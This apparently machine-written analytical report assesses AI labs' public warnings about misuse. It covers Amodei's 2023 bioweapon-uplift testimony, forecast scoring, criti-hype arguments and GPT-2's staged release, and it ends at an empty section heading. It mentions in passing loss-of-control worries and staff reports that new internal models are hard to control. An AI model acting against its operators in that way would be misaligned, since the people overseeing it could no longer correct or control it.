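# The track record of AI labs' and insiders' public warnings about when AI misuse will become dangerous

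## What counts as a warning and how it can be scored

In July 2023 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warned a US Senate subcommittee that within two to three years AI systems might be able to supply the expert knowledge that most would-be makers of biological weapons lack. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), he called this a "substantial risk" unless appropriate safeguards were in place, and said it could greatly widen the range of people technically able to carry out a large-scale attack.

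AI companies and insiders have issued many public warnings about misuse, which means people deliberately using an AI system to do harm. Insiders are current or former employees who speak in their own name. The warnings cover disinformation and cyberattacks as well as biology, and often include a date. Loss of control, where the system itself acts against its operators' wishes, is a separate worry, which Amodei classed as long-term.

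Governments act on warnings about AI misuse. In *The PPOu Framework*, Goldstein and Sastry (2024), who worked at Georgetown University and OpenAI respectively, point out that people have cited malicious use as a reason to restrict access to AI models, regulate them, and halt the development of more capable ones. They add that it is often unclear whether such concerns misjudge the likelihood of harm. To find out, people need to agree in advance on what a given warning claimed.

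### The parts of a warning

A complete warning has six parts: who acts, what the AI adds, what harm follows, by when, how likely it is, and on what condition. Amodei's written testimony has all six, though some are vague. By the end of the hearing, there were two other versions of the warning. The chairman, Senator Richard Blumenthal, had read the testimony beforehand and paraphrased the witnesses in his opening remarks, and Amodei then gave a shorter version aloud. Hendrix (2023) published both in *Transcript*.

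| Part | Amodei, written | Amodei, spoken | Blumenthal's paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | A wider range of actors | "Many more actors" | Not stated |
| What the AI adds | All the missing expert steps | The same | Not stated |
| What harm follows | More actors have the technical capability for a large-scale biological attack | More actors can "carry out" such attacks | Some of the most severe biological dangers |
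| By when | Two to three years | Two to three years | Two years, perhaps less |
| How likely | "Substantial risk" | "Substantial risk" | Not stated |
| On what condition | If appropriate safeguards are missing | None in that sentence | None |

Someone checking the warning later could reach a different verdict from each column. The written version is about technical capability, so years without an attack do not count against it. The spoken sentence sounds more like a forecast of attacks, although Amodei's verb, "enabling", strictly still concerns ability. The paraphrase omits the upper end of the window (the period within which the danger is supposed to arrive) and any doubt. Within two weeks, *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* (Center for AI Policy, 2023) quoted the spoken sentence and the paraphrase, leaving out the condition.

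Who misuses a technology can matter as much as when they do. Goldstein and Sastry recall that in the 1980s US government analysts feared that public source code for encryption would let the Soviets break into American networks. That did not happen, but criminals used encryption to hide what they were doing. A defense built on the original warning would have addressed the wrong actor and the wrong kind of misuse.

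### Four levels of outcome

The same two researchers divide the study of malicious use into stages: whether a system can do the harmful task at all, how well it does it, and whether anyone uses it that way in practice. It helps to split actual use into attempts and damage, which gives four levels at which a warning can come true:

1. The model shows the ability in tests.
2. The model helps people in a controlled study.
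3. Someone tries to misuse it.
4. Real harm results.

Evidence for test ability comes mostly from red-teaming, in which experts act as adversaries and try to make the model produce the dangerous behavior. Success shows that the model has the ability, but failure is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because a better prompt or an added software tool may bring out an ability that the testers missed.

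Controlled studies measure uplift, which is how much better people do a task with AI than with other resources, such as the internet. In a 2023 exercise that Goldstein and Sastry describe, students at MIT got a chatbot to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens, and policymakers and the press took notice. But no group did the same task with an ordinary search engine, so the exercise could not show that the chatbot had added anything. Later studies that did make this comparison gave what Goldstein and Sastry call a messier picture.

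Attempts are harder to count. Companies monitor their users, journalists investigate, and researchers keep databases of incidents, but people planning serious harm hide what they are doing, so the count will be too low. The number of attempts also matters, because one terrorist asking a chatbot one question is a different finding from dozens of groups doing so routinely.

Suppose a lab warns that within two years AI will let amateurs defraud banks with forged documents. Two years later, a model produces convincing forgeries in tests. In a controlled study, amateurs with the model do no better than amateurs with photo-editing software. A few people try it on real banks, but no bank loses money. The lab can cite the tests as proof that it was right, and a critic can point to the absence of losses. Both describe the record accurately, and their dispute can't be settled because the lab never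 specified which of these levels it meant.

Which level matters most depends on how the warning will be used. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the research organization RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) argue that security policy should respond mainly to demonstrated ability, since a model that can help design a pathogen is a concern from the day it exists. They concede that whether the ability changes anything also depends on real-world barriers. A legislator who has to act early will reasonably look at tests and controlled studies. Someone asking whether the labs described the world correctly has to look at all four levels and should not treat success at one as success at the others.

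### Scoring a stated probability

For warnings that come with a number, meteorologists worked out a method long ago. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed scoring weather forecasts by the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that does not. In the version now usual, the Brier score for *n* forecasts with probabilities *p* and outcomes *x* is the average of those squared gaps:

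$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - x_i)^2$$

Lower is better. A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. Someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25 whatever happens, which makes a handy yardstick. (Brier added up the gaps for rain and for no rain, so his original scores are twice as large and run from 0 to 2.)

The error is squared so that forecasters have no reason to report a probability they don't believe. If a forecaster believes 70% and says 70%, she can expect an average score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she says 100% to sound forceful, she can expect to score 0 seven times in ten and 1 the other three, for an average of 0.30. If she says 50%, she gets 0.25. Reporting her actual belief gives the lowest, and therefore best, expected score, and the same holds for any other probability.

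Forecasts can also be checked for calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the things she calls 70% likely will occur. Brier checked this on a series of 85 rain forecasts. When the forecasters put the chance of rain at 80% or more, it rained half the time. When they put it at 60 to 79%, it rained 40% of the time. They could tell wetter days from drier ones, but they overstated the chance of rain across most of the scale. A series of AI warnings could likewise distinguish greater dangers from lesser ones while overstating how likely most of them are.

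Most AI warnings, though, have no number in them. Those worded with "could" are the hardest to score, because nothing can refute them. If AI could enable an attack by 2025 and no attack comes, it remains true that it could have. Sherman Kent illustrated this with a ten-horse race in *Words of Estimative Probability*, his 1960s essay on drafting US intelligence estimates. It is possible that any of the horses will win, even the one with three legs.

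"Substantial risk" expresses a likelihood, but nobody can tell how high. Kent had run into this problem in 1951, when he and his colleagues wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". A State Department official asked him what odds they meant. Kent said he had been thinking of 65 to 35 in favor of an attack, which jolted the official, who had read the phrase as much weaker. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had approved the wording, and their figures ranged from 20% to 80%. No attack came in 1951, so the Brier score for that sentence ranges from 0.04 if it meant 20% to 0.64 if it meant 80%.

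*The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* reports Wark's survey of 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers. He counted a word as having an agreed meaning when at least 70% of respondents put it within ten points of the most common answer. "Probably" easily met that standard, so a warning that uses it can be roughly scored. "Could", "might" and "serious possibility" did not. Wark tested "substantial" only as a word of quantity, as in "a substantial portion", and 36% of respondents rejected it as not measurable. Respondents also disagreed about vague dates. Some took "next few years" to mean two to three years, and others extended it to four or five.

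A few warnings prove little about a forecaster's accuracy, even when they include numerical probabilities. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives 70% to each of five independent events, about one time in six two or fewer will happen and she will look like an alarmist. If another forecaster says 70% when the true chance is 50%, nearly one time in five four or more of his events will happen and he will look prescient. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* argues that a figure of 17% from a superforecaster, someone with an outstanding record in predicting world events, is informative because the same person has said 17% about hundreds of other things, and roughly 17% of those happened.

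No lab has hundreds of resolved misuse warnings, and those it has are not independent. Five warnings about biology from the same company may all rest on one guess about how fast models improve. If so, they will be right or wrong together and count for little more than one. A good record on other kinds of forecasts can't make up for this lack of data because, as Sarma and colleagues note, a forecaster may be well calibrated on short-term, precisely worded questions and poorly calibrated on long-term, vague ones.

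Scoring is almost useless for judging forecasts of rare catastrophes. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, by Narayanan and Kapoor, is about human extinction, but its arithmetic applies to any very unlikely disaster. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. He overstates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of ten thousand, yet his Brier penalty is only 0.0001 (0.01 squared) each time the disaster doesn't happen. They estimate that it would take about a trillion forecasts for the more accurate forecaster to have a 95% chance of scoring better. A lab could therefore habitually inflate tiny risks to 1% for its whole existence without its scores revealing it.

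### Why a false alarm need not be an error

Suppose a missed threat does 1,000 units of harm, a warning does 10, and warning about a real threat prevents all the harm the threat would have done. If *p* is the probability of the threat, staying silent does 1,000 × *p* units of harm on average, and warning does 10. The two are equal when *p* is 1%, and above that it is better to warn. At 2%, silence does 20 units of harm on average and warning does 10, so a sensible person warns, even though the threat turns out not to be there 98 times out of 100.

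Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, uses the same ratio to explain panic. If running away uses 100 calories and a lion attack does harm equivalent to losing 10,000, an animal should run from any noise with more than a 1% chance of being a lion. Near that threshold, 99% of its flights are false alarms, even though it is responding correctly. Epidemiologists face the same trade-off in deciding when to impose restrictions, and *Asymmetric limits on timely interventions from noisy epidemic data* weighs the harm of acting too late against the harm of acting too early.

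The official US standard for tornado warnings allows up to 71% of them to be false alarms, according to *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's National Weather Service* (Bewley, Brinson and colleagues, 2025). Forecasters met this target in nine of the twelve years reviewed, but they consistently missed a second target, which was for warnings to cover an average of at least 72% of a tornado's duration. The two targets conflict. The National Weather Service explains that issuing fewer warnings would reduce false alarms, but more tornadoes would then arrive without warning.

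So a lab whose warnings mostly fail to come true may still have been right to give them. The strength of this defense depends on the assumptions. If the alarm averts only a tenth of the loss, because governments respond slowly or badly, the break-even point in the example rises from 1% to 10%. Alarms also do more harm when repeated, because people stop listening. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* reports that, other things being equal, a rise of one standard deviation in an area's false-alarm ratio increases expected tornado deaths by 12% to 29%. Anyone can also justify any alarm by assuming a large enough loss from the missed threat, an objection Sarma and colleagues make to arguments for preparing early for advanced AI. The harms of excessive precaution, such as rules that favor large companies over small ones, are easy to leave out of the calculation because they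 are diffuse and slow to appear.

The calculation justifies sounding the alarm but not overstating the probability, and this further limit matters more for judging the labs. A company that believes the chance of some attack is 2%, says so, and urges precautions has behaved well even if nothing happens. If it believes 2% but tells the public that the attack is likely, it has misinformed them, even if the precautions are a small burden. Many published warnings blur this distinction by sounding the alarm without giving a probability.

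### Warnings that prevent what they predict

The harm a warning predicts can fail to happen because people acted on the warning. Amodei's prediction could fail this way, since he made it conditional on missing safeguards and, in the same testimony, described safeguards Anthropic had already added. Anthropic had trained its model to be less likely to answer dangerous questions about biology, and had added systems to detect and disrupt users who broke its rules. If nobody misuses a model with these safeguards, the warning may be part of the reason.

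A forecast can also help bring about what it predicts. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's Law, the observation that computer chips improve at a steady rate, which came true partly because the whole industry planned around it as a target. They argue that forecasts of rapid AI progress can likewise speed up that progress by attracting money and talent. A warning that AI will soon be powerful enough to be dangerous is also a forecast of rapid progress.

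Self-prevention can excuse every miss, because a lab can take credit whenever it warns and nothing happens. Some of these claims can be checked by asking whether the speaker stated the condition beforehand and whether anyone then took a specific measure inside the window. The measure also has to work at the level where the warning failed. Filters on a commercial chatbot might explain why nobody misused it, but not why the underlying model lacked the ability when tested without them.

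A more telling check is to look at models without safeguards. Amodei cautioned that not every developer would act responsibly, and that bad actors might repurpose open-source models, which anyone can download and alter. If unprotected models reach the ability he described and no harm follows, safeguards on other companies' products are a poor explanation for the lack of harm. If harm comes from the unprotected models but not from the protected ones, the claim that safeguards prevent harm looks strong.

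Where people clearly met the condition, it is fairest to count the warning as neither a success nor a failure. Deciding whether they met Amodei's condition of "appropriate guardrails" takes judgment, because he did not specify which guardrails would have been enough.

### Which warnings survive to be scored

Well-known warnings are a poor sample of all warnings. Journalists repeat the dramatic ones, and critics bring up the dramatic ones that failed. Both overlook cautious forecasts in technical reports that proved correct. Other warnings never become public. Amodei told the senators that Anthropic had briefed a number of US officials on its biology research, and he offered more detail in private. Outsiders cannot check what he or his colleagues forecast in those meetings.

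Harms that nobody warned about are even harder to count, because a list of warnings can show how many came true but leaves out any harm that no lab had mentioned. Tornado forecasters address this by measuring both the share of warnings that were false alarms and the share of tornadoes that were forecast. For AI, the second measure requires starting from known cases of misuse and searching for earlier predictions of them. According to Sarma and colleagues, nobody systematically tracked past predictions about when advanced AI would arrive, and most of those predictions were informal and had vague targets. A search for past misuse warnings faces much the same problems.

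For each warning, this report records the exact words, the time window, the highest level of outcome that events have reached, and the date they reached it. It uses a Brier score only where the speaker gave a probability. For Amodei's warning, it quotes the written testimony, with the spoken version beside it. The window closes in July 2026, three years after the hearing. His claim concerns what AI systems can do and what people could do with them, so tests and controlled studies are more direct evidence than whether an attack has occurred.

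If a speaker said only "soon", the scorer should leave the window blank and not fill it in later with a date that suits an argument. The date of the outcome needs the same care, because if the danger appears a year after the window closes, the speaker got the timing wrong. The timing may have been what mattered to a government deciding when to spend money on defenses. A late danger still gives the speaker a better record than one that never appears.

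## Three views of the labs' warnings

People tend to explain an AI company's public warnings about its own product in one of three ways. The company's staff may have seen a danger before anyone else could. They may be advertising, or hoping for laws that suit them. Or they may be more frightened than the company admits, which would make the public warnings too mild or too late.

Much of the recent argument is about loss of control, because it intensified in September 2026 when Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that AI could kill everyone. But most of the reasoning concerns what the speakers know and what they stand to gain, so it also applies to warnings about misuse. Those warnings are easier to check, since some of the periods they covered have already ended.

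### Sound and early

People inside the labs work with models that nobody else has seen. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. An Anthropic mathematician used one of them to produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 150 years. Judging the danger from the products on sale therefore means relying on old evidence.

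Staff also watch the trend from one model to the next. Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, worked at OpenAI in 2019, when it built the text generator GPT-2 and at first released only part of it. In 2024 he recalled in his newsletter, *Import AI*, that his colleagues had trained versions ranging from 120 million to 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and had seen ability jump with size. They were already picturing GPT-2's successors. Some critics dismissed the GPT-2 announcement as "weird marketing for a trinket".

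According to the record on openparliament.ca, AI researcher David Krueger told Canadian members of parliament that it was "demonstrably false" to call the worry a corporate stunt. He pointed out that the concerns go back decades, to before OpenAI and Anthropic existed. He allowed that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote a product, but he thought they were mostly desperate, because they were a few years from building something that scared them and hoped somebody would step in to defuse the race. Clark writes in *Import AI 410* that many people go into AI policy because they literally believe badly managed AI could end the world. This is decent evidence that the alarm is sincere, but much weaker evidence that any particular warning is right, since a company can sincerely hold an old worry and still pick the wrong year.

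Clark's verdict on GPT-2 is the most useful statement of this view, because he explains how his own side went wrong. In 2019 OpenAI had listed four malicious uses: writing misleading news, impersonating people online, automating abusive or fake posts, and automating spam and phishing (messages that trick people into handing over passwords and the like). Five years later Clark judged that all four had happened, but mostly with much better systems released far later. They also mattered less than he had expected. Probably the most disruptive use of language models was churning out low-grade text to make money, which OpenAI had not listed.

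He compared this to financial trading, where someone can be right about a price and still go broke before the market reaches it. He argued that when people understand a technology well, what they forecast will eventually happen, but they have "a poor record" of saying when, at what scale and how severely. He thought his team had erred partly by asking what an evil OpenAI would do with the model, when few organizations have OpenAI's skills and money. Misuse spread only once companies had built tools that anyone could operate. The team had also done too few experiments. It had compared synthetic news articles with real ones, but it had no evidence for the claim about impersonation.

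Clark is grading his own predictions here, and fairly generously. The 2019 list had no dates, so the evidence that OpenAI expected these harms soon is Clark's recollection that they had seemed imminent. Some of the items were bound to come true eventually, because people will use almost any good text generator to write misleading news. In 2026 Clark went back to giving dates, predicting that an AI system able to build a better version of itself unaided would more likely than not exist by the end of 2028. The New Republic's *The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* reproduces the remark. That forecast at least has a deadline and a rough probability, so people will be able to score it.

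### Promotion, or a bid for favorable rules

Critics call this kind of publicity "criti-hype". Lee Vinsel, who studies science and technology at Virginia Tech, coined the word in 2021 for criticism that "both feeds and feeds on hype" (Leigh Phillips, *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk*, Jacobin, 2026).

People first applied the term "criti-hype" to outsiders who attacked a company while believing its boasts. Cory Doctorow gave an example in April 2022, in Pluralistic's *Don't believe Obama's Big Tech criti-hype*. Barack Obama had blamed social media algorithms for radicalizing people. Doctorow replied that Google and Facebook charge advertisers extra by claiming they can control what people do, so a former president who accepts the claim helps sell the ads. He thought the evidence for such control was thin. When Facebook ran an experiment to get 61 million users to vote, it gained about 280,000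 extra voters, less than half of one percent.

In March 2023 Narayanan and Kapoor applied the word to AI in AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*. The letter asked labs for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that its signatories were ostensibly criticizing careless companies but made the models out to be much more powerful than they were. Vinsel discussed the idea on a Vice podcast, *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*. By October 2026 the meaning had shifted again, and Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, used the word for "hyperbolic self-criticism" by the companies.

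Doctorow accused Obama of being fooled. The criticism has since shifted to companies' interests, because a company may make money by exaggerating the dangers of its own product.

Brian Merchant argued early on, in the Los Angeles Times' *Afraid of AI?* (2023), that frightening people could be profitable. OpenAI's chief scientist had just said that it would at some point be "quite easy" to do great harm with the company's models. Merchant thought such remarks made ordinary users want to try the scary new thing. He thought they also made corporate managers, who mattered more to OpenAI's income, fear that competitors were about to adopt a technology that powerful, and buy it to avoid being left behind.

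By 2026, critics focused more on investors. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, argues that stories about rogue AI attract press coverage and impress investors, while the companies pose a greater threat to the environment. Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, points to Anthropic's and OpenAI's planned share sales. He reasons that companies that want to be the most valuable in history need to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and that an AI able to wipe out civilization could surely handle someone's work email.

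None of this requires anyone to lie. Coxon had insisted that his warning was "not a marketing stunt", and Serazio answers that a warning can be both alarmist and advertising, whether or not the speaker means it to be. A warning about a real risk can also make money. Richard Seymour goes further in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). He doesn't doubt that Coxon and his former colleagues believe what they say, but he argues that this belief keeps the business going, because people who expect someone to build a dangerous machine conclude that conscientious people like themselves had better build it first. If Serazio and Seymour are right, it is a mistake to look for insincerity, and proof of sincerity doesn't clear the companies.

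Another complaint concerns accuracy. AI companies voluntarily publish system cards, documents that describe how a model was trained and what went wrong in testing. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) suggests that the alarming passages are more effective than paid advertising. Its example is a widely repeated story in the GPT-4 system card, from which OpenAI left out the testers' prompts and interventions. Such an omission makes a model look more capable than it was, and outsiders can check for it without knowing the company's motives.

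The critics do not quite agree on what the companies want from regulation. Jones reports a growing suspicion of regulatory capture, meaning rules shaped to serve the companies they are meant to restrain. Here, the companies would be backing laws that raise costs for smaller rivals. Narayanan and Kapoor noted that fear of disinformation gives a lab a perfect reason to keep its models closed, and that OpenAI had used it to justify publishing so little about GPT-4. But the Montreal AI Ethics Institute presents talk of danger as a way to hold off regulators, and Truthdig's *Discipline and Punish* (2026) as a way to misdirect them. A company could want all of these things if it preferred rules about remote dangers to rules about present ones. Testing this requires looking at which bills the companies supported and which they opposed.

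The most popular argument for cynicism is that the companies keep building the technology they warn about. In *Dear AI Companies*, Newport compares them to Ford announcing that its pickup trucks might soon burst into flames and that it could do nothing about it while less cautious carmakers existed. He argues that the labs should stop work at once if they believe their warnings, and that otherwise they are frightening millions of people for profit. In The New Republic, J. P. Meyboom finds Amodei's proposed remedies, such as transparency laws and progressive taxation, too modest for someone who thinks civilization may be in danger within a year or two.

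Newport leaves out people who, as Seymour describes, sincerely believe that stopping would only hand the work to someone worse. Meyboom partly accepts this view, saying that a lab that stopped would lose its staff and investors while China carried on. Newport's dilemma is even weaker when applied to misuse. Banks warn customers about fraud and still offer accounts, and nobody considers them hypocrites. A lab that sees a small chance of someone using its model in an attack can reasonably keep selling it if it adds safeguards and describes the risk honestly.

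In a Jacobin essay replying to Seymour and others on the left, Phillips grants that Silicon Valley has hyped one thing after another, from cryptocurrency to the metaverse, and that earlier predictions of doom came to nothing. But he objects that the boy who cried wolf lived in a country with wolves, so false alarms don't prove there is no danger. That is fair, but it doesn't show that the people giving the warnings are reliable. A critic could agree with Phillips and still ask how many of the labs' previous warnings were false.

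### Too mild or too late

The opposite complaint is that the labs' public warnings understate the risks their staff see. More than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills that many employees no longer think the newest internal models can be released safely. Some want the companies to stop training new ones. Employees said they feared executives would put profit before safety, and several thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

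Competition is the usual explanation. The pressures that Meyboom says prevent any company from stopping also discourage companies from saying anything that would oblige them to stop. A lab loses nothing by saying that AI may be dangerous in a few years, but if it says that the model it plans to sell next month is dangerous, it has to delay the sale or explain why it won't. On this view, the labs become less candid as the dangers get closer to their own products.

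The idea that people in AI say more in private goes back to at least May 2023, when more than 350 researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, which organized the statement, called it a "coming out". He said in Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* that many people in the field would express such concerns privately. The article also quotes Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, who called the statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm".

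The two companies dispute that they are holding back. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down "even when it costs us", and that it had already delayed part of the training of a recent model to improve security. Some of the bluntest statements have come from people who still work at the two companies. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%, and wrote that the company did not yet have a plan for controlling superintelligence. Anthropic would be unlikely to let him post that if it were set on hiding its employees' fears.

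It is also unclear who inside the labs is most worried. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport quotes Hubinger's colleague Samuel Marks, who wrote that, in general, "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Mills's sources, however, found executives out of touch. Both could be right if senior researchers worry more than the executives they report to, or if executives worry but don't act on it. Neither claim rests on a survey. Alarmed employees have more reason than contented ones to talk to a reporter, so the views of two dozen of them don't show what the typical employee believes. Most of what they described was difficulty controlling the models, which doesn't show that the labs are understating misuse.

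### What the record should look like

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not make its Claude Mythos Preview model generally available because it was so much more capable than earlier models. The announcement could be prudence, advertising (roughly how the Montreal AI Ethics Institute treats it), or one disclosure among many that the company ought to have made. A single event rarely settles which view is right. A long series of warnings is more informative, because each view implies a different pattern.

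| | If the warnings are sound and early | If they are promotion | If they are too mild or too late |
|---|---|---|---|
| How they miss | The danger comes, but often after the stated date | The danger stays small or never comes, and new dates replace the old ones | The danger comes before the stated date, or no lab had mentioned it |
| When companies issue them | When tests show a new ability | Near launches, fundraising and votes on AI laws | After an incident, a leak or a resignation |
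| What outsiders find | They agree once they can test the same models | They test the same models and find less than the company claimed | They find more than the company disclosed |

Missed predictions are hard to judge because, just after the predicted window closes, a warning that was early looks the same as one that was false, and its defenders can always ask for another year. Clark reported in 2024 that the misuses predicted for GPT-2 had arrived, but someone scoring those predictions in 2020 might well have called them hype. Researchers can measure how late each danger arrived and whether the delays are shrinking.

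The timing of warnings is also easy to misread. Labs test a new model most heavily just before launch, so honest warnings will cluster around launches. Fundraising is a better test, because a funding round doesn't make a model more dangerous. Meyboom notes that Amodei published a long essay on the dangers of AI in January 2026, and that Anthropic raised $30 billion 17 days later. But a gap that short could easily occur by chance. Suppose a company raises money every six months and issues ten warnings between rounds, on random days. Each warning has about a 9% chance of falling in the last 17 days before the next round, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.91¹⁰, or about 61%. To show a pattern, a critic would have to list every warning and every funding round, including the warnings that don't fit the pattern.

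Even a clear pattern in the timing would show only why the companies spoke when they did. If Serazio is right that a warning can be true and still be advertising, the labs' warnings could cluster around share sales and still come true when predicted. Their accuracy has to be judged by outcomes, and an inaccurate warning would not imply a bad motive.

Agreement from outsiders is the strongest evidence when they have tested the models themselves. Few commentators on either side have done so, and the commentators also have their own interests. Jones, for instance, was writing for a campaign that organizes marches against AI.

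The disagreement is about four questions. The first is whether the dangers arrived on time. Clark's position is stronger if they arrived late, the critics' if they never grew, and the worried employees' if they came early. The second is whether insiders know more than outsiders. If they forecast no better than well-informed people without access, there is little reason to defer to them, however sincere they are. The third is whether incentives distort the labs' warnings, and in which direction. Fundraising and lobbying could make warnings stronger while competition makes them weaker, even within one company. The fourth is whether anyone acts on the warnings. Jones thinks constant alarms have left the public unable to tell whether a lab is warning of a catastrophe or preparing to sell shares. If he is right, even an accurate warning may now do little good.

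## Warnings about disinformation, from GPT-2 to elections

Warnings about disinformation have had the longest time to come true. OpenAI gave its best-known warning in February 2019, and the elections that Sam Altman and others worried about in 2023 took place the following year. Researchers have since counted cases and run experiments, which allow a rough check of whether the danger arrived when predicted.

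### What OpenAI announced in 2019

OpenAI introduced GPT-2 on February 14, 2019, in a blog post, *Better language models and their implications*. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, both then at OpenAI, helped write the post. The model had learned to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages, and could continue a given opening for a page or more, though it usually needed a few tries to do this well. About half its attempts were reasonable on familiar subjects such as Brexit. It could do badly on technical subjects, and it sometimes described fires burning under water.

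OpenAI withheld the full 1.5-billion-parameter model, the training data and the training code. It published a technical paper and a version less than a tenth of the size. It said it did this out of concern that people would use large language models to "generate deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". OpenAI wrote that it could "imagine" the four malicious uses that Clark later graded, from fake news to phishing, but it gave no dates or probabilities for them. It was not sure that withholding the model was right, and it knew that some outsiders could reproduce it. It hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss the problem.

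OpenAI made one firmer, testable claim in the post. It wrote that GPT-2, taken with earlier work on synthetic images, audio and video, implied that technology was "reducing the cost of generating fake content and waging disinformation campaigns". The evidence from 2024 supports the claim that fake content became cheaper to generate, but not the claim that disinformation campaigns became cheaper to wage.

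The phrase "too dangerous to release", which many people remember OpenAI using about GPT-2, is not in the post. According to The Next Web, OpenAI had emailed selected journalists under embargo, and the email mixed news about one model with a discussion of the ethics of releasing models in general. Headlines merged the two. OpenAI's representatives later explained that they hadn't known whether the model was dangerous and that their concern was mainly about text generators as a class. Seven years later, The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, an article about Anthropic's decision to withhold Claude Mythos Preview, still attributed the phrase to OpenAI.

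OpenAI deserves some of the blame for this. The researcher Matt Gardner complained that it had given journalists early access when no researcher he knew of had seen the large model, and he concluded that the company "intentionally blew it up". If a company holds back a product and briefs the press about it, readers will naturally infer that the product is dangerous. The claim that the model was too dangerous to release looked wrong within the year, when OpenAI released it and no wave of fake news followed. The weaker claim, that people could use models like this to write fake news, was true when OpenAI published it, and it is hard to see what could have made it false.

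### Nine months of staged release

In May 2019 OpenAI adopted a "staged release" of GPT-2, publishing larger versions one at a time and studying the effects of each before releasing the next. It gave selected partners early access to the largest versions for research.

| 2019 | Largest public version | What OpenAI reported at that point |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | It had concerns about misuse but no cases |
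| May | 355 million | Many others could already train a model this capable |
| August | 774 million | More than five groups had replicated GPT-2 |
| November | 1.5 billion (the full model) | "No strong evidence of misuse so far" |

The partners tested whether the fears were reasonable. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* describes an experiment by Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell University, in which 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, against 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had generated and selected the GPT-2 articles, to imitate how a propagandist would work. Cornell also had readers rate the credibility of different model sizes out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. In *GPT-2 1.5B release*, which Synced (2019) dates to November 5, OpenAI cited the small increase between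 the last two scores as a reason to release the full model.

These figures show that GPT-2 could fool readers, but they don't measure uplift, because Cornell compared the model with the New York Times rather than with a hired propagandist. OpenAI did cite one comparison with propaganda written by people, which found that articles from a similar model, Grover, could be more plausible. At the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, researchers retrained GPT-2 on extremist writing and got it to produce propaganda for four ideologies. This also tested only what the model could do, since the researchers were not extremists.

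OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95% of GPT-2's output, but judged it too weak to use alone. Suppose one article in a hundred is synthetic and the detector classifies both synthetic and human-written articles correctly 95% of the time. Out of 10,000 articles, it would catch 95 of the 100 synthetic ones and wrongly flag 495 of the 9,900 human-written ones, so most of the articles it flagged would be human-written.

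OpenAI had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found no one doing so. It acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat. OpenAI reported this on the day it released the full model, so the finding covers only the nine months of the smaller versions and any copies other people had built.

By late August, two master's students at Brown University who had never worked on language models had reproduced the full GPT-2 model and published it. *OpenGPT-2* put the computing cost at about $50,000, and Google provided the computers. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues argued that releasing the model would help defenders, because the best tools for spotting synthetic text were the models that generated it. By 2024, anyone could train a model of that class for around $20, according to *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024). When costs fall that fast, withholding a model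 can delay copies only briefly.

OpenAI's defenders mostly valued staged release as a precedent. In MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, said that staged release hadn't been particularly useful for work so easy to replicate, but that later projects might adopt it. Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, of which OpenAI was a member, called it "a useful experiment". Oren Etzioni, whose own institute had staged the release of Grover, applauded the intent but wondered "whether all the fanfare was warranted". The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision to withhold the full model, on the grounds that fake media had never been so easy to make and people had never relied so much on social media for the truth.

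For several years the precedent had little effect. As The Decoder recounts, labs settled on adding safeguards to their models and then releasing them.

OpenAI's caution is also a poor explanation for the lack of misuse. The Brown students' copy was public from August and OpenAI's own from November, and anyone could run either without a filter. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan point out in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* that similar fears about AI fakes before the 2020 US election did not come true either.

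### The election warnings of 2023

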